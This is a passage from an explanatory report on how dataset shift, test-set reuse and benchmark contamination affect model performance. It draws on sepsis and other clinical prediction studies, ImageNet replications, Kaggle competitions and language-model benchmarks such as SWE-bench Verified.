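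The distribution gap is the effect of dataset shift on the model's expected loss. It can be negative, as it was for the fever alert when sepsis became rarer and the error rate fell from 16% to 15.6%. A negative distribution gap can hide an adaptivity gap. For example, a heavily tuned model may match its published result because the new hospital's patients are easier to classify.

Developers reduce overfitting by training on more cases from P, or by regularisation, which penalises complicated models during training. Neither removes a distribution gap. In the concept-shift example, a new virus cut the risk of sepsis among feverish patients from 30% to 10%. Ten times as many records from before the virus would give a more precise estimate of the old 30% risk, but the current risk would still be 10%. More data from P can narrow the gap only when the model was weak on a type of patient that was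 rare under P and is common under Q. Old records of those patients are still informative, but the developers had too few of them.

### Splitting a ten-point drop

Suppose the sepsis model has an error rate of 10% on a held-out set that its developers have reused many times, 12% on a fresh sample of records from the same hospital and period, and 20% in deployment. If the samples are large enough for sampling error to be negligible, overfitting to the reused held-out set accounts for two of the ten extra percentage points, and dataset shift accounts for the other eight.

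With only 2,000 records in each sample, the 95% interval around the eight-point effect of the shift would be about ±2.3 points, so the shift would still be clear. The interval around the two-point adaptivity gap would be about ±1.9 points, so the developers could barely distinguish the gap from zero.

Without the fresh sample, nobody can tell how much of the ten-point difference comes from adaptivity and how much from shift. The supplier could blame the hospital's patients for all of it, the hospital could blame the supplier's tuning, and figures of 10% and 20% would fit either explanation. The remedy depends on the cause. If the whole difference is due to adaptivity, the model is as good as it ever was and only the published figure needs correcting. If it is due to shift, the model may need new training data or a different threshold.

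The easiest safeguard is to set aside some records at the start and leave them untouched until someone needs them. Recht and colleagues knew of no such reserve for either image benchmark they wanted to check, so they tried to recreate the original test sets from scratch.

### Two image benchmarks, rebuilt

The benchmarks were CIFAR-10, described earlier, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes. By 2019 researchers had been competing on both for almost a decade, often tuning their models directly on the test images, so any serious damage from test-set reuse should have shown up on these benchmarks.

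For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues drew new images from Tiny Images, the source of the originals, and matched the mix of search keywords within each class. Two graduate students on the team labelled the new images, a job that other students had done for the first set. For ImageNet, the team searched Flickr for pictures uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They showed the candidates in grids of 48 to paid online workers, who picked out the images that contained a given object. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who picked it is its *selection frequency*. For the new test set, the team chose ten images from each class so that their selection frequencies matched those of the original images.

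The group then tested existing models, from methods that predate modern neural networks to the best of 2018, on the old and new sets. Every model did worse on the new images.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| New test images | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Fall in accuracy | 3 to 15 points | 11 to 14 points |
| Best model on the old set | 98.4%, then 95.5% | 82.9%, then 72.2% |
| Slope of new accuracy against old | 1.69 | 1.11 |
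| 95% interval for the slope | 1.63 to 1.76 | 1.07 to 1.19 |

The ranges come from the paper, although one ImageNet model in its results lost only 10.3 points. The test sets are too large for chance to explain drops of this size.

The models kept almost the same order on the new images. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first, and the best ImageNet model fell only to third. A straight line fitted the relation between old and new accuracy well, and Recht and colleagues base their main argument on its slope. Later models have been through more rounds of tuning on the same test images, so they should have the largest adaptivity gaps. If adaptivity explained the drops, the most accurate models would lose the most, and the slope would be below 1. But the most accurate models lost the least, and on ImageNet each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with 1.11 points on the new ones.

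Recht and colleagues therefore concluded that most of the drop was a distribution gap, and a second experiment supported this conclusion. From the same pool of Flickr candidates, they assembled two more test sets using images that more of the workers had picked. All three sets contained correctly labelled images, but their results differed. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the matched set, 3.2 points lower on the intermediate one and 2.1 points higher on the one with the clearest images. The choice of photographs alone changed average accuracy by about 14 points. This looks like covariate shift, since the mix of images changed while the right label for each image did not.

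The argument from the slope has a weakness, which the paper acknowledges. If tuning on the test set had inflated every model's score by about the same number of points, the ranking would survive and the slope would not fall. Ruling that out would require new images from exactly the original distribution.

### How much of the ImageNet drop was an accident

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the new ImageNet images were harder than Recht and colleagues had intended. The error came from matching the new images to the originals using ratings from ten workers per image, which give only a rough estimate of how clear an image is. ImageNet's makers had already removed most unclear images, but the Flickr pool still contained them. A highly rated Flickr image was therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same rating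 to be a mediocre image that its ten workers had overrated.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with two piles of coins, one fair and one rigged to land heads every time. If you flip each coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will also land heads every time, and only more flips can distinguish it from a rigged coin.

Engstrom and colleagues measured the selection frequencies again by showing each image to 40 new workers. Recht and colleagues had measured averages of 71% for the old images and 73% for the new ones. The new measurements were 85.2% and 80.7%, so the replica's images, which had seemed slightly clearer, actually scored four to five points lower. Both figures probably rose because the workers were screened more strictly. The stricter screening does not explain the replica's lower score, because the original workers' data also showed the bias. When Engstrom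 and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers' responses per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

They then estimated how accurate the models would have been if the new images had been as clear as the old. A simple reweighting by the 40-worker readings cut the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those readings are also noisy, so they tried two further corrections. A standard statistical correction left a drop of 4.6 points, and a fuller model of the workers' judgements left 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. On the last estimate, the bias in selection accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points, or 69%.

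The correction also changed the slope to 1.01 ± 0.09, so better models no longer clearly lose less accuracy than weaker ones. With a slope of 1, every model loses about the same amount, and Recht and colleagues could not rule out adaptivity as the cause of a uniform loss. The remaining 3.6 points might come from adaptivity, a further distribution gap, or bias that the correction missed, such as a change over the years in what workers accept as a good picture of a throne.

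Even so, the reply does little to support the idea that tuning caused the drop. The new images really were less clear, so the 8.1 points are a distribution gap. Engstrom and colleagues showed only that this gap came from an error in building the replica. Unless the rest of the shift made the new images easier, adaptivity can explain at most about 3.6 points, or 5 at the upper end of the margin. For a hospital, the more useful finding may be that a careful team following documented procedures failed to reproduce a distribution and did not notice.

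### Reuse of test sets in competitions

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a cleaner test of adaptivity. It usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout the competition and can adjust their models in response, but they learn their private scores only after the deadline. Both parts come from P, so the private part provides the fresh sample that the ten-point example lacked. The distribution gap is zero, and any difference between the two scores comes from adaptivity or chance.

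Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions and some with up to 35,000. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In most of these, the average difference was within two percentage points and as likely to favour the public score as the private one. In one of the four largest, the top tenth of submissions had public scores about a point higher than their private scores. Statistical tests found differences larger than chance in many competitions, but some test sets had 200,000 cases or more, enough for even trivial differences to be detected.

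Five competitions had larger gaps. Three of them had very small public or private test sets, and a fourth had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. The fifth concerned surfaces that a robot had touched, and its organisers confirmed that the public and private test sets were not a proper random split. That gap probably came from a difference in distribution, but a reader who saw only the scores would have attributed it to overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that shift may be a more pressing problem than test-set reuse, and that 10,000 cases is a reasonable minimum for a test set that many people will reuse. A test set the size of the 440-patient Dutch sepsis one described earlier would offer little protection against overfitting if developers used it repeatedly.

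Individual contestants can overfit a public leaderboard. *The Ladder*, a 2015 paper by Blum and Hardt which proposed a more reliable leaderboard, cites numerous complaints about inflated scores on Kaggle's forums. In a contest to detect traces of the Higgs boson, one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. It led the public ranking but finished eighth, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020).

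More recent opinion is divided. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) accepts that reuse has done little harm in practice, but relies on the same two studies and adds no new data. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) warns that contestants can easily overfit the public leaderboard. Part of its evidence comes from competitions selected for having the widest gaps between public and private scores, so they cannot show how common such gaps are. Roelofs and colleagues' survey is the better guide to what usually happens, at least for classification with large test sets.

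The risk of overfitting to a test set is greater when the set is small and used many times. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) recounts that by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks and acknowledged the risk of overfitting. With 100 tasks, the standard deviation due to chance can be as high as five percentage points, so the best of many similar entries could look far better than it was. Nobody outside had seen the tasks, but the reported scores were enough to create the risk.

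### Test items in the training data

Large language models can also suffer from *contamination*, which occurs when the internet text in their training data includes the questions and answers of a public test. Contamination lowers the model's loss on S, and so raises its score, by more than it lowers the expected loss on new questions of the same kind. This widens the first bracket in the identity, R_P − R̂_S, even if nobody has looked at a test score, because the contaminated part of S has in effect become training data.

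Contamination is not dataset shift, because it would inflate the score even if users' questions came from the same distribution, P, as the test questions. Testing on fresh questions from P would reveal the inflation, as it would for ordinary tuning on the test set.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, shows how hard this is to avoid. In each task, a model must fix a real fault in public software, and the human programmer's fix is also public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a test in which the company used its GPT-5 model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, over as many as 15 turns each. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. Gemini did so in one case when given only the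 task's identification number.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark after concluding that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to it in training. The audit showed contamination at three competing companies but did not estimate how many points of any model's score were due to it, so the adaptivity gap remains unknown.

The same audit also found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the description never mentioned. These flaws lower a good model's score, while contamination raises it. A model that remembers the original fix may know the unstated name, so contamination can also help it pass a flawed test. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. It has since audited that benchmark too, after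 the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### Scores before and after a training cutoff

A common way to check for contamination is to compare a model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) did this for medicine in *LiveMedBench*. They collected 2,756 cases posted in online medical communities since January 2023, with answers from verified doctors, and graded 38 language models against the doctors' advice. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 39.2%. Of the 38 models, 84% scored lower on cases from after their cutoff, which Yan and colleagues take as confirmation of pervasive contamination.

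Some of the drop could be concept shift caused by new treatment guidelines introduced between the two periods, which would be a distribution gap. Yan and colleagues' results partly support this explanation, because the models recovered much of the lost performance when they could retrieve medical information. Access to a new guideline can supply missing knowledge, but it is less likely to restore a score that memorised answers had inflated. The before-and-after comparison therefore has the same limitation as the figures of 10% and 20% in the sepsis example. It gives only the sum of the two gaps, because there is no fresh sample from the earlier period to separate them.

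Rewording the questions without changing their dates gets closer to an answer. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) took a set of programming problems on which GPT-4 and GPT-4o were known to do worse when the problems dated from after the models' cutoffs. They had another model reword each problem so that the same solution still worked, and the clear drop disappeared. If the later problems had just been harder, the drop should have remained after the rewording. This suggests that the models had recognised the wording of the older problems, though the test covered only two models and the rewording may have changed the difficulty in ways that nobody measured.

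The group also wrote two types of question from the same scientific papers. Models mostly did worse on papers from after their cutoff when they had to fill in words missing from an abstract. On multi-step problems derived from a paper's theorem, eight models scored 2.2 points higher on average on the later papers. But steady scores across the cutoff do not show that a test is free of contamination. The researchers took a model whose training data are public, chose 40 papers it had certainly seen, and traced which training documents most influenced its answers. The source paper was the most influential document for 77.5% of the fill-in questions and only 17.5% of the derived ones. Zhang, Dev and colleagues conclude that a drop after the cutoff is a fragile sign of contamination and needs support from other methods.

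*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) compared GPT-4o's success rate on programming tasks from before and after its training cutoff. In Java the model solved 52.0% of the earlier tasks and 32.8% of the later ones, and in Scala 35.8% and 21.6%. Its success rate stayed low and level in OCaml and Haskell, which are much rarer in training data. If the later tasks were harder, scores should have fallen in all four languages. Contamination therefore explains the pattern better, although scores that start low have little room to fall.

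Contamination may also distort rankings more than test-set reuse did on ImageNet. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that models were 5 to 26 points more accurate on questions whose outcomes were settled before their cutoff. The ranking on all 208 questions correlated at only 0.53 with the ranking on the 94 clean ones, and Claude Opus fell from second place on the full set to ninth on the clean set. Some of this change is probably chance, because 94 questions is a small sample. But contamination favours whichever models saw the answers, whereas a decade of tuning on the same images seems to have helped competing models about equally, if at all.

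### When a model relies on an incidental cue

The identity divides a drop in performance into three terms, but the word "overfitting" does not correspond neatly to them. For example, people differ on whether to apply it to the melanoma detector described earlier, whose specificity changed when surgeons' ink was visible on the skin.

As an extreme example, suppose that in a hospital's photographs, 90% of melanomas have ink around them because a surgeon has marked them for removal, and 10% of harmless moles do. A model that classifies by ink alone is right 90% of the time on both training and held-out photographs, and a million more photographs from the same hospital would not change that figure. A second model that used the appearance of the mole itself might also score 90%, so overall accuracy would give no reason to prefer it. At a clinic where nobody marks the skin before photographing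 it, the ink model labels every photograph harmless and misses every melanoma.

By the definitions used here, the ink model has not overfitted. Its training error equals its expected loss under P, the adaptivity gap is zero, and the distribution gap accounts for all of its failure at the clinic. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) likewise lists generalisation error and "distributional error" as separate types, and uses the latter only for the extra error that arises when the development and deployment data no longer share a distribution.

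Other writers would say that the model has overfitted to the hospital. Roelofs and colleagues note that "overfitting" is often an umbrella term for any unwanted drop in performance, including one due to distribution shift, and they use "adaptive overfitting" for the narrower effect they measured. The broad usage makes some sense, because the model did learn something peculiar to the place its data came from. Its practical drawback is that the usual remedy for overfitting is more data of the same kind, and more photographs from that hospital would contain the same ink.

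## Why a good result on a past period does not guarantee the next

Suppose a hospital has tested a sepsis model on last year's records and wants to know how often the model will be wrong next year. With P for the distribution of last year's patients and Q for next year's, the error rate it wants is

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)].

The term outside the bracket is the generalisation error, and the bracketed term is the distribution gap. Validation estimates only the generalisation error. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes validation as a guarantee of a model's overall performance on future data drawn from P. The guarantee is sound, but the hospital can't know in advance whether next year's patients will be drawn from P.

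### What a larger test set leaves unknown

If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the n held-out cases are independent, Hoeffding's inequality states that the probability of the validation error differing from the generalisation error by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). Setting this bound to 5% gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n), which is about 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 cases and 0.14 for a million. The formula does not account for any gap between the validation and deployment distributions, and adding validation cases does not reduce that gap.

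A model's error rate cannot differ between P and Q by more than the *total variation distance* between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. This is because the error rate is the probability that the model is wrong, which is a single event. The same limit applies to the average of any loss between 0 and 1.

In the fever alert example described earlier, patients fall into four groups, according to whether they have a fever and whether they have sepsis. The distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the four groups' shares. For the covariate shift, the distance is 20 percentage points, and the error rate rose by 13.5 points. For both the concept shift and the prior-probability shift, the distance is 4 points, but the error rate rose by 4 points after the concept shift and fell by 0.4 after the prior-probability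 shift. A hospital therefore couldn't tell from the distance alone whether its model was about to get better or worse.

Nobody can calculate the distance before the new patients arrive, and even afterwards it is hard to estimate for a model with many inputs. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) compares models' performance instead of distributions, partly because its data were too sparse to cover the possible combinations of inputs. The limit can also be too loose to be useful. If a laboratory starts to report one blood value in different units, almost none of the new records could have occurred under P, so the distance is close to 1 and the limit allows any error rate.

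### Assumptions that would support a forecast

To forecast next year's error rate, the hospital has to assume something about Q. The strongest assumption is that Q equals P, in which case last year's error rate carries over unchanged. Weaker assumptions require some facts about the new patients. If only the frequency of sepsis changes, the fever alert will still miss 25% of septic patients and wrongly flag 15.2% of the others, so its error rate will be

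0.25 × π + 0.152 × (1 − π),

where π is the new frequency. At 4% this gives the 15.6% in the earlier example. If only the mix of inputs changes, the hospital can use the reweighting described earlier, provided that the old records include every kind of patient now arriving. In both cases the difficult word is "only". The hospital can check it once enough outcomes have arrived from Q, but by then it can measure the error rate directly.

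Another approach treats the years as a sample. Suppose the hospital has measured ten year-on-year changes in the model's error rate, and the next change is *exchangeable* with them, so that each of the eleven is equally likely to be the worst. The probability that the error rate will worsen more next year than in any of the previous ten is then one in eleven. The calculation uses no data from next year, but it assumes that events such as a pandemic or a new record system are no more likely next year than they were in the earlier years.

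Developers often have only one measurement of how much a model's performance changes from year to year, from a test on the year after the training data. Suppose the yearly changes vary around zero with a standard deviation of three percentage points. A test on a million patients would measure one year's change almost perfectly, but the following year's change is a separate draw and could easily be five or six points in either direction. The developers would not know that the standard deviation is three, because a test on one later year gives only one change, however many patients it includes, and the spread cannot be estimated from a single change.

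### Random, temporal and prospective tests

Developers can choose test cases in several ways, which differ in what stays the same between development and test.

| Design | Test cases | What stays the same | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | A random share of the records used for development | Period, hospital, equipment, medical practice, data extraction | Every change over time |
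| Temporal validation | Stored records from a later period | Usually the hospital and the method of extraction | Differences between stored and live data, and changes after the test period |
| Prospective validation | Live data as they arrive | Usually the hospital | Changes after the test period and, if staff don't see the output, the effects of using it |

With a random split, training and test patients come from the same months, wards and machines, so changes over time affect both sets alike. Researchers who use public hospital data often have to split at random, because the publishers shift each patient's dates by a random amount to protect privacy. In *Rethinking clinical prediction*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2018) added the year of care to MIMIC, a public database of hospital records, and found that the AUROC of models predicting death fell by 0.3 on data from ten years later.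 That would take a model from 0.85 to 0.55, little better than chance. According to Finlayson and colleagues' supplement, Nestor's group later (2019) traced a sudden deterioration to a switch in the hospital's data software, so the fall need not have been gradual.

A newer edition, MIMIC-IV, gives the three-year period in which each patient received care. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) used it to compare the two designs. The researchers trained and tested one model on patients split at random across the whole period. They trained another on patients from 2008–2010, then tested it on other patients from those years and on each later period.

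Temporal validation picks up changes between two periods, but it relies on stored data. Prospective validation also picks up differences between stored and live data for the same patients. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Otles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) noted that few researchers reported prospective results, which was one reason so little was known about how much models deteriorate in use. Even a good prospective result covers only the period of the study and does not guarantee the same performance afterwards.

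### When doctors order different tests

Suchi Saria's research group at Johns Hopkins University trained a model on hospital records from 2011 to 2013. The model did well on records from 2014 but badly on records from 2015, after the ordering of laboratory tests had changed. A hospital that adopted the model because of its 2014 result would have followed good practice and still received poor predictions in 2015. The case shows that a model can pass temporal validation and fail the next year, though one case cannot show how common such failures are.

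A change in how doctors order tests can affect a model even if the patients' blood is the same. Suppose doctors order a lactate test for the 100 of every 1,000 patients who worry them most, and 40 of the 100 have sepsis. A model can learn that the order itself signals a 40% risk. The hospital then adds the test to a standard admission panel, so that 500 patients have it, of whom 60 have sepsis. The order now signals a 12% risk, but the model still uses 40%, so it will raise many false alarms. Finlayson and colleagues warn in their supplement that routine ordering may artificially inflate patients' risk scores.

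Such signals can predict outcomes well. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year in 2005–2006. For 118 of 174 laboratory tests (68%), data about when doctors ordered the test predicted survival more accurately than the result did. Separately, the presence of an order for a test, whatever the result, was significantly associated with survival for 233 of 272 tests (86%). The supplement by Finlayson and colleagues gives the first figure as up to 86%, but that percentage comes from the second finding.

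In any one year, a model that uses the timing of test orders will often beat one that ignores it, and a random split of that year's data will favour the model that uses it. The advantage lasts only while doctors keep ordering tests in the same way. Agniel and colleagues argue that researchers can still use the timing to learn about a patient's health if they model the healthcare process explicitly.

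In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) later proposed a way to examine the risk without waiting for habits to change. They took the position of an outside reviewer, such as a drug regulator, who wants to know which ordering patterns would make a sepsis model perform badly. Using 10,000 held-out patients, they estimated how far accuracy could fall if doctors changed which patients they tested, given the patients' demographics and disease. The reviewer still has to decide which aspect of the data might change, and a stress test on laboratory ordering offers no protection against a new virus.

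### Models that tie on past data

In the extreme melanoma example, a model that looked for surgeons' ink and a model that looked at the mole each correctly classified 90% of the hospital's photographs. D'Amour and colleagues call this *underspecification*, meaning that the training procedure could return many models that perform equally well on held-out data. They distinguish it from a conflict in which the misleading cue improves the score on past data. In such a conflict, every well-trained model will tend to share the defect, whereas under underspecification some of the models may be fine, but the developers cannot tell which from the held-out data.

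Two versions of a model can fit past data equally well and still make very different predictions, as a simple epidemic model shows. Its two unknowns are β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the number of days that person is infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D per day. That rate is 0.2 if β is 0.7 and D is 2, and it is also 0.2 if β is 0.25 and D is 20. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, and more precise early counts would not distinguish them. But less than 5% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with about 48% at the peak of the second. In a simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude depending on the arbitrary value of D from which training started.

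Researchers trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The versions covered three kinds of network, with five random starting points for each. On ordinary test data they performed almost equally, scoring between 34.6 and 36.6 on a scale based on precision and recall. The researchers then altered the test records by moving every event to a different time of day and removing blood tests outside a basic panel. The scores fell and spread further apart. In response to the altered records, two versions that differed only in their random starting point changed their decisions mostly for different patients or at different times.

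The experiment shows that versions that did equally well on past data differed in what they relied on. It doesn't show how they would have done in a later year, because the alterations were artificial and, as D'Amour and colleagues concede, the time of day and the extra tests carry some real information about the kidneys. In a preliminary result, a version trained without the time of day did equally well on the ordinary test, so removing a fragile cue need not reduce accuracy.

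A past ranking of models predicts the next ranking better on some problems than on others. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set, the models kept almost the same order. But when D'Amour and colleagues tested 1,000 genetic models that predicted pressure inside the eye, the ranking on British participants had a correlation of only 0.135 with the ranking on participants classed as non-British. For the non-British group, choosing the model that did best on British data was therefore barely better than choosing at random.

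The ranking of models can also reverse with time. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (2023) compared logistic regression, a simple statistical method, with a more flexible neural network and collection of decision trees. On American records of colon and lung cancer, both flexible methods performed better than logistic regression while the training data were less than four years old, and worse once the data were older. On breast cancer and organ transplant records, the decision trees performed best throughout. A hospital that plans to leave a model unchanged for five years could therefore choose the wrong one if it tests the candidates only on patients from the year after the training data.

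### An outdated model or a harder period

If a model performs worse in a later period, it may be out of date, or the later patients may be harder for any model to predict. Comparing the model's old and new results cannot separate the two explanations, but training a second model on the later period can. With f_old and f_new for the two models,

R_Q(f_old) − R_P(f_old) = [R_Q(f_old) − R_Q(f_new)] + [R_Q(f_new) − R_P(f_old)].

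Testing a model trained on the earlier period and one trained on the later period on the same later patients shows how much performance is lost by using the outdated model. Comparing each model's performance on its own period shows how much harder the later period is, provided that both models had enough training data.

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, used this design on a Boston hospital's intensive-care records in MIMIC-IV. They divided patients into four groups by year of care, from 2008–2010 to 2017–2019. Four hours after a patient's admission, their neural networks predicted whether the patient would die in hospital within a week, stay more than three further days, develop sepsis within a week, or need invasive ventilation within a day. They trained networks on the 2008–2010 group, tested them on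 each later group, and compared them with networks trained on that later group.

The difference was largest for sepsis. For patients from 2017–2019, the oldest model's AUROC was 0.090 lower (95% interval 0.080 to 0.101) than that of the model trained on those years. The difference was also noticeable for long stays, and smaller for death and ventilation. Guo and colleagues illustrated the sepsis result with a ward of 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, and an alarm for anyone whose predicted risk exceeds 10%.

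| Trained on | Tested on | Sensitivity | Specificity | Septic patients missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 65% | 72% | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 57% | 64% | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 76% | 68% | 3 | 29 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 61% | 74% | 4 | 23 |

The newest model did about as well on 2017–2019 patients as the oldest had done on its own period, so the later patients were not much harder to predict. Most of the oldest model's decline came from being out of date. That decline meant one more missed case and seven more false alarms per 100 patients. Whether that matters depends on the ward, but it sounds less alarming than a significant fall in AUROC. Some of the differences between rows also reflect calibration, since the threshold was fixed.

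This method works only in hindsight, because nobody in 2010 could have trained a model on patients from 2017. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their best case is unrealistic for a deployed model. It is also unclear from the three-year groups whether the decline was steady or sudden.

Guo and colleagues also tested training methods designed to resist shift. Some of these methods look for relationships that hold in every past period and so may also hold in the next. Others also use up to 1,500 unlabelled records from the new period to make the old and new data look alike to the model. Some of the resulting models did slightly better than models trained in the ordinary way on the same 2008–2016 data, and others did slightly worse. Tuning usually led to settings so weak that the methods had little effect, and stronger settings did not help.

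This failure fits the formal argument. A relationship that held through three past periods has survived only the changes in those periods. Unless we know what kind of change comes next, a method can't identify which relationships will survive it. Ji and colleagues cite a more encouraging 2023 result from Guo's group, in which *foundation models* (large models first trained on a broad collection of health records) improved robustness to changes over time.

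### A thousand prediction tasks in insurance claims

Ji and colleagues applied the same comparison to far more outcomes, using an insurer's data on over 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. For each of 242 outcomes, including diagnoses, procedures and abnormal laboratory results, they trained one model on each year from 2014 to 2020 where the data allowed. They counted an outcome as shifted in a given year if that year's model beat the previous year's model on the new data by a statistically significant margin of more than 0.01 in AUROC.

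Of 1,010 combinations of outcome and year, 98 (9.7%) had shifted, and 62 of these were in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Each outcome could appear only once in 2020, so at least a quarter of that year's combinations had shifted. In earlier years, 36 of at least 768 combinations had shifted, or fewer than 5%. Good results from yearly checks of these models through 2019 would therefore have been a poor guide to 2020.

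One of the earlier shifts could hardly have been predicted from the claims alone. In 2019 the share of patients who received an inpatient consultation fell from 0.52% to 0.35%, but among those with congestive heart failure it fell from 7.5% to 1.8%. According to Ji and colleagues, Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, had stopped paying for them. A model trained on 2018 claims had learned a relationship that was accurate until the payment rule changed.

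Ji and colleagues also tried the more common method of checking whether the old model's AUROC had dropped since the previous year. It flagged 72 combinations, only 37 of which were among the 98. For one blood-clotting test, the old model's AUROC fell but a new model did no better, so retraining would not have helped. For colonoscopies in 2020, the old model's AUROC rose, but a model trained on 2020 data did much better. A hospital that tracked only the old model's AUROC would have seen an improvement and kept using the outdated model.

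Ji and colleagues also searched for groups of patients for whom the older model did worse, and found at least one in 93.0% of the combinations. This figure is easy to overinterpret, because the search targeted such patients and could use the outcome itself to define them. If doctors began screening for cancer at 45 instead of 50, for example, the affected group would be people aged 45 to 50 who turned out to have cancer, and nobody could identify them in advance. The researchers confirmed the differences on held-out patients, so the groups were not simply products of chance.

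The 9.7% could instead be too low for models that stay in service longer. Each comparison covers a single year, so an AUROC decline of 0.008 every year would never count as a shift, although it would add up to 0.04 after five years.

### Malware, industrial data and a psychiatric service

Outside medicine, random splits have made some problems look closer to solved than they were. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) examined detectors of malicious Android apps, for which researchers had published scores of up to 0.99 out of 1. It re-evaluated three detectors using about 129,000 apps from a three-year period and concluded that the earlier results were inflated. One reason was that the training data included apps newer than some of the test apps, so the detectors had learned from later malware, which a deployed detector cannot do. Another was that the share of malware in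 the data did not match the share in real use.

Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024), in *TabReD*, studied the tables of customer and transaction data common in industry. They found that academic benchmarks often lack the dates needed for a temporal split, and assembled eight industrial datasets that have them. Testing on later data, with the larger sets of inputs typical of industry, changed the ranking of methods. Simple neural networks and collections of decision trees did best, while several more elaborate methods lost their advantage. Both studies show that the choice of split can change a conclusion, but neither gives a rate of decline that could be applied to a hospital.

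Güneysu and Benk Ayaz (2026), in *Predicting Clinical Management Decisions from Referral Information*, used referral notes, age, sex and the referring department to predict six kinds of decision by child psychiatrists at a university hospital in Tokat, Turkey. They trained their models on 447 patients from 2013–2019 and tested them, unchanged, on 209 from 2022–2025. The models' AUROC was 0.532, close to chance, for psychosocial treatment and reached 0.587 for additional assessment. Decisions about medication were easier to predict.

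Güneysu and Benk Ayaz advise against treating the difference between these results and the internal ones as a measure of decline. Their internal figures came from cross-validation on all 656 patients, including the later ones. Their main measure also depends on how common each decision is, and those frequencies had changed. There were no records from 2017 or 2020–2021, and the mix of departments referring patients had changed. Because the later period included only 209 patients, the study is better evidence that models for the same service can perform very differently from one another than it is of how much any model's performance had declined over time.

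The years are missing because of a shortage of clinicians in 2017 and administrative changes during the pandemic. Güneysu and Benk Ayaz therefore present their study as a test across two interrupted periods of service rather than a measure of how a model's performance changes over time.

### Models that kept their performance

Some models hardly decline over time. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019) reports a test of this on intensive-care patients. The researchers trained a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2015 and tested them all on the same patients, admitted in 2016, so that differences between test years could not distort the comparison. Models trained on more recent years did slightly better, but even the model trained on data from 2008 performed nearly as well as the newest.

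All eight comparisons tested models on data from 2016. They show that older models still worked that year, with gaps of up to eight years between training and use, longer than in most studies. A hospital could reasonably conclude that a model of this kind need not be retrained every year, but the results could have been different in 2017 if that year had been unusual.

Stability was also the more common result in the larger studies. By Ji and colleagues' criteria, about 90% of the combinations of outcome and year in the claims data showed no shift across the whole population. In MIMIC-IV, models predicting death and ventilation that were trained on 2008–2016 data sometimes did as well on 2017–2019 patients as models trained on those later years. In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, logistic regression was the best of three methods on MIMIC-IV at the start and remained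 so as the training data aged.

Guo and colleagues did not investigate why some tasks were more stable than others. One plausible reason is that death means the same thing every year, whereas a record of sepsis depends partly on which patients doctors choose to test and treat. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Nestor and colleagues also predicted death, using an earlier edition of the same database, and saw AUROC fall by 0.3. The hospital's switch from the CareVue record system to MetaVision may matter more. Nestor and colleagues' data spanned the switch, while Guo and colleagues used only MetaVision records.

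## Changes in how data are recorded and delivered

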